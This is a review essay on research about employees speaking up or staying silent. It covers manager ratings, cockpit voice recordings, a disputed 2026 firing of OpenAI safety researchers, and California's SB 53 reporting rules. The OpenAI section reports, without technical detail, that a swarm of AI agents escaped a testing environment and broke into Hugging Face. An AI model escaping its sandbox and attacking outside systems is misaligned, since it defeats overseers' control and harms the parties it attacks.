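A rule that people follow without thinking can still be right. In three studies, reported in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) tested whether managers react differently to employees who challenge existing practice than to those who support it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Topic: Upward Communication* summarizes the studies.

The first study used data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who spoke in support of existing practice received better performance ratings, and those who challenged it were more often rated as poor performers. This could mean that bosses punish people who challenge them, or that people who are struggling find more to object to.

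An experiment helps separate these explanations. Burris asked 45 business students and working professionals to act as managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current policy. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse performers than supporters, and were less willing to adopt their ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a small bookstore chain would supply a new music department. Members who challenged more again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions. Burris attributes the reaction to managers seeing challengers as disloyal and threatening.

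These results support the beliefs about careers and about bosses who identify with current practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* adds that leaders may feel especially threatened when a proposal concerns something they helped create. This is not separate evidence, because the article cites the same 2012 paper.

However, Burris compared challenging with supporting, while an employee with a concern usually chooses between challenging and saying nothing. The gap in ratings may exist only because praising current policy raised the supporters' ratings. If silent employees would have been rated no higher than challengers, staying quiet would not have protected them. Participants in the first experiment also judged a stranger on paper, whereas a real manager might be more forgiving after seeing years of an employee's good work.

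A much larger study, *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013), is more encouraging. It compared the views of 7,578 employees and 335 managers on how much each employee spoke up. Employees had favorable outcomes, measured by performance ratings and dismissals, when they and their manager agreed that they spoke up a lot. Good employees may find it easier to be heard, but this result does not fit a simple rule that speaking up damages careers.

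Whom the employee tells also matters. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence as mixed on whether managers reward or punish voice in their ratings, but their own field studies suggest that speakers do better when the listener can act. According to INFORMS's *Speaking Up and Getting Results* (2023), a press release on this research, speaking up to bosses with the authority and resources to address an issue was associated with a 12–15% increase in implemented ideas and later sales performance, while speaking up to peers was associated with a 10% decrease. An employee who avoids everyone above the immediate boss may therefore be avoiding the people most able to help.

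Research described by the University of Notre Dame found that leaders were no more receptive to warnings from employees they felt close to than from others, and that employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to give warnings.

The risk of speaking up probably also depends on the subject. Detert (2025), in *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, gives examples of what people dare not tell their bosses, including that the bosses take most of the credit and all of the bonus money. Caution is easy to defend with a complaint like that and harder to defend with an idea such as a better way to sort returns, yet the 2011 interviewees held back improvement ideas too.

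### If a rule is partly right

Telling employees that their fears are groundless would be a mistake, because some managers do penalize challenges, probably including the insecure managers in the 2014 study by Fast and colleagues. A false promise of safety would also give employees another reason to believe the unspoken rule against speaking up.

An unspoken rule against speaking up is hard to correct from experience when it is partly accurate. Suppose one manager in ten punishes criticism and the other nine welcome it. An employee who speaks up will usually find that nothing bad happens. An employee who always stays silent never learns this, but does hear about the colleague whom the tenth manager punished. The rule can also make sense for the individual but harm the organization, because only the speaker is punished, while everyone benefits from a good idea.

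Managers who want to weaken the rule should therefore start by making sure that people who challenge a policy do not get worse ratings for it. Knoll and colleagues argue that announcements will not change beliefs this well learned, and that people need to see repeated, consistent behavior that contradicts them. For example, a manager could ask for half-formed worries in a meeting, thank whoever offers one, and do the same the following month. Knoll and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, having teams discuss their unspoken rules together, since members may share them.

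The rules about manners need less correction. Raising a problem with the boss privately first does little harm when there is time and the boss can fix it. Waiting for a private moment becomes a problem when the decision is about to be made or the boss has already failed to act.

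## Raising safety concerns: evidence from cockpits and a dispute at an AI company

Most of the studies described so far asked people about everyday matters such as workflow, policies and ideas for improvement. Morrison (2022; in print 2023) reviewed 158 papers in *Employee Voice and Silence* and points out that the standard questionnaires do not measure whether people report fraud, harassment or other misconduct. Researchers tended to assume that voice that helps others also helps the organization, so they learned little about cases such as Enron and Wells Fargo, where employees knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet.

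Morrison also defines voice as informal upward communication, which leaves out external whistleblowing. An engineer who gives up on her managers and calls a regulator may appear in a survey as someone who says little at work. Wilkinson, Knoll and colleagues (2021), in *New Trajectories in Worker Voice*, treat whistleblowing as a sign that voice inside the organization has failed, because people often turn to it as a last resort. They add that whistleblower laws may help too late, after years of distress, and do nothing for the many people who leave without telling anyone.

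In *Pro-Social or Pro-Management?* (2016), Michael Barry and Adrian Wilkinson objected more broadly that researchers in organizational behavior count speaking up as voice only when it benefits the organization. This definition excludes employees who want to challenge management, or who want a say in their working lives for its own sake. Scholars of employment relations also complain that the field ignores unions, works councils and formal rights. Morrison keeps the narrower definition but accepts that the neglect of collective and formal voice is a gap.

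The gap matters for safety because, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, industrial workers needed unions to secure basic protections such as health and safety. A union representative can raise a danger without revealing who noticed it, and a formal right to consultation does not depend on a manager being open to concerns. However, the narrower definition has a practical advantage, because a remark to a manager and a works council vote probably have different causes, and researchers who combined them in one questionnaire might be unable to explain either.

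### Speaking up in the cockpit

Cockpit voice recorders capture what crews said while an accident was developing, whereas questionnaires depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) collected transcripts from 172 accidents, with 14,128 turns of conversation. They coded where crew members raised safety concerns (safety voice) and how others responded (safety listening). They then compared the results with a measure of power distance, the degree to which people in a culture accept large inequalities of power.

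Crew members spoke up in all but two of the 172 accidents. Noort and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an accident happened because the crew stayed silent, or that speaking up is enough to prevent one. A well-known example is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. As the KLM aircraft began its takeoff, the flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear of the runway. The captain said it was and carried on.

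Crews counted in the 99% may have spoken up once but left most of their worries unspoken, or spoken too late or too vaguely to change anything. The sample also contains only accidents, so it leaves out flights that ended safely because someone spoke up, such as when a first officer's warning led the captain to abandon a landing. The recordings therefore cannot show how often speaking up prevents accidents, and they probably make it look less effective than it is.

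Power distance and the way others listened both helped explain how much crews voiced safety concerns. Voice and listening also changed over the decades in which airlines adopted crew resource management, which trains crews in communication and teamwork across ranks, but only in settings with low power distance. Noort and colleagues take this as a sign that the training partly worked. Aircraft and procedures changed over the same decades, so the training may not be the only cause.

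Morrison describes a study of 33 countries in which higher power distance was associated with more silence out of resignation and to protect others, but not out of fear. This casts doubt on the idea that junior crew in more hierarchical cultures are simply more frightened. For a first officer in such a culture, a reason to think the captain will listen may matter more than a promise that nobody will punish him.

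Findings from cockpits may not carry over to offices, because pilots share the danger, have minutes to act and know whom to tell. An employee who suspects that a product is unsafe may face no personal danger, be able to put off speaking up for months and be unsure who is responsible.

Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The Voice Bystander Effect*, argued that the more widely a problem is known among employees, the less responsible each of them feels for telling a manager. They expected this effect to be strongest where colleagues have good relationships with the manager, because each person can then assume that somebody better placed will speak up. A study of teams in a Fortune 500 company and two experiments supported the argument.

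This could also explain why many of the 2003 interviewees and their colleagues kept quiet about problems they all knew of. If each person thinks someone else has already reported the problem, they may all stay silent without feeling afraid or resigned. Good relations with the boss, which should make speaking up safer, could even make this kind of silence more likely.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

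In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR in that investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

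OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

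The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had kept to the company's norms as they understood them. They wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

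Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited their contact with outsiders as the reason for firing them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he was talking too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording leaves open whether the contact with METR was one of the reasons for the firings.

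The three feared that the dismissals would deter colleagues from raising concerns. Wang thought the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader denied that the company fires people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. These included keeping outside auditors inside the company and setting clear rules for working with them.

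Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported on October 31 that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers at the company. They also wanted its pause on models to continue until there was independent oversight. The request did not settle whose account of the dismissals was right.

### What colleagues might conclude

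Morrison and Milliken's model suggests that employees will work out together what the dismissals at OpenAI mean, and that they may generalize from an event as small as one critic's missed promotion. The dismissals were far more visible than that, and colleagues had to interpret them without a full explanation.

Employees could reasonably conclude that it is dangerous to raise any safety concern, to talk to outside evaluators, or to handle confidential information carelessly. Only the last conclusion would leave internal voice unharmed. People who already hold an unspoken rule against challenging authority may settle on the first, because it confirms what they believed. Those who worked with the three may know enough to reject one account or the other.

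Any chilling effect would probably affect warnings more than suggestions, because warnings depend more on psychological safety. It might also be hard to detect, since voice and silence are only weakly related. Employees could debate research plans as actively as before while keeping their most serious worries to themselves. The research leader's memo may have reassured people that the company wanted outside auditors. But agreeing with a recommendation mainly addresses the belief that speaking up is futile, and an employee can believe that the company accepts good advice and still be afraid to give it.

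One disputed case cannot test these predictions. Without an agreed reason for the dismissals, nobody can say whether they were punishment for voice. The evidence that they discouraged others from speaking up comes from three people who had already left, and employees who had gone quiet would be unlikely to say so publicly. Other events were also influencing employees at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. The usual questionnaires would miss this kind of collective voice.

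A proper test would need anonymous surveys from before and after the dismissals, covering safety staff and a comparison group elsewhere in the company. The surveys would have to measure how many concerns people noticed and how many they withheld. A fall in reports would not be enough, because it could result from more fear, fewer problems or a new rule about who handles them.

There is also little research on coworkers who witness someone speaking up. Nieberle and Fladerer note that even a recent model of how voice affects relationships covers only the speaker and the manager.

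OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for withholding details about former employees. It could still reduce the guesswork by publishing rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, who must approve it, and what happens after an honest mistake. The letter asked for something similar. Even if the company was entirely right about the three researchers, clear rules would help their colleagues tell an ordinary conversation from a violation.

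### Matching remedies to causes

Fairly strong evidence closely ties psychological safety to silence, but it does not show which protections create safety. Anonymity is the obvious candidate, since nobody can retaliate against an unknown person or label them a troublemaker. In *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?* (Harvard Business Review, 2016), James Detert and Ethan Burris warned that it can also backfire. Offering anonymity may suggest that speaking openly is dangerous, managers may try to identify the source, and investigators may be unable to act without revealing who complained.

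Anonymity is also weaker in small groups. If only three people attended the meeting where a problem came up, a report about that meeting narrows the possible authors to three. Specialized safety teams at an AI company may often have this problem, so they also need protection that works once everyone knows who spoke. The company could have someone outside the employee's management chain review any dismissal or poor rating that follows a safety report.

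In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, so the reports may not have caused the difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a company is getting worse when reports increase.

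When employees believe speaking up is futile, a visible response is the better remedy. The belief that speaking up will have an impact predicts voice better than psychological safety does, and in the cockpit study, crews' voice varied with how others listened. Neither finding comes from an experiment in which managers began replying to every concern. But replying takes little effort, and even an explanation of why nothing changed shows that someone checked the concern. The reply should come from someone with the power to act, who may not be the employee's own boss.

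To counter unspoken rules about speaking up, a manager could tell employees explicitly that they need neither solid data nor a solution to report a worry, and that the safety team will do the checking. The evidence for this remedy is the weakest, because researchers have measured these beliefs far more than they have tried to change them. If training by whole airlines changed behavior only where power distance was low, as in the cockpit study, a sentence in a policy document will not do much on its own.

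These may not help when people keep quiet because others also know about the problem. A manager can make one person responsible for reporting a known problem, or tell everyone that duplicate reports are welcome. Ten reports of one fault take some time to read, but they also show how widespread it is.

### California's internal reporting channel

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, includes several of these remedies. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to run an internal reporting channel.

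| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Employees covered | Those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Grounds for a report | A good-faith belief that information indicates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules |
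| Anonymity | The employee may report anonymously |
| Updates | Monthly, on the status of the investigation and the actions taken |
| Senior oversight | Officers and directors see reports and responses at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses |

Anonymity addresses employees' fear of speaking up, and the monthly updates address their belief that doing so is futile. The law also helps employees who would hesitate to bypass their boss, because it requires that reports go to directors. An ordinary anonymous letter allows no reply, so to send updates the company would need something like a numbered mailbox, where an unidentified employee can read them and answer questions.

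The law requires a level of belief low enough to suit early warnings. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, though protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a danger or violation. But the law covers a narrow range of concerns. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who notices that a monitoring tool has become slightly less reliable may not know whether that qualifies. Someone who already believes that a concern needs solid data could easily take the legal wording as confirmation.

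SB 53's coverage is also narrow. A technician or product engineer may spot a danger without being responsible for assessing it, and the law does not require the company to open its reporting channel to them. The retaliation rules protect disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. They do not cover disclosures to independent evaluators such as METR. So whatever the truth about the OpenAI dismissals, staff who work with evaluators still depend heavily on their company's own rules.

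A company could go further than the law by opening the channel to all staff and contractors and inviting concerns about problems much less serious than a catastrophe. Even then, people may not use the channel for everything. Morrison cites a finding that employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective, holding back what might disturb group harmony. A safety channel could have a similar effect if employees come to see it as the place for grave accusations and stop mentioning smaller problems in meetings. A company can check for this by regularly asking staff in an anonymous survey what they noticed and decided not to report.
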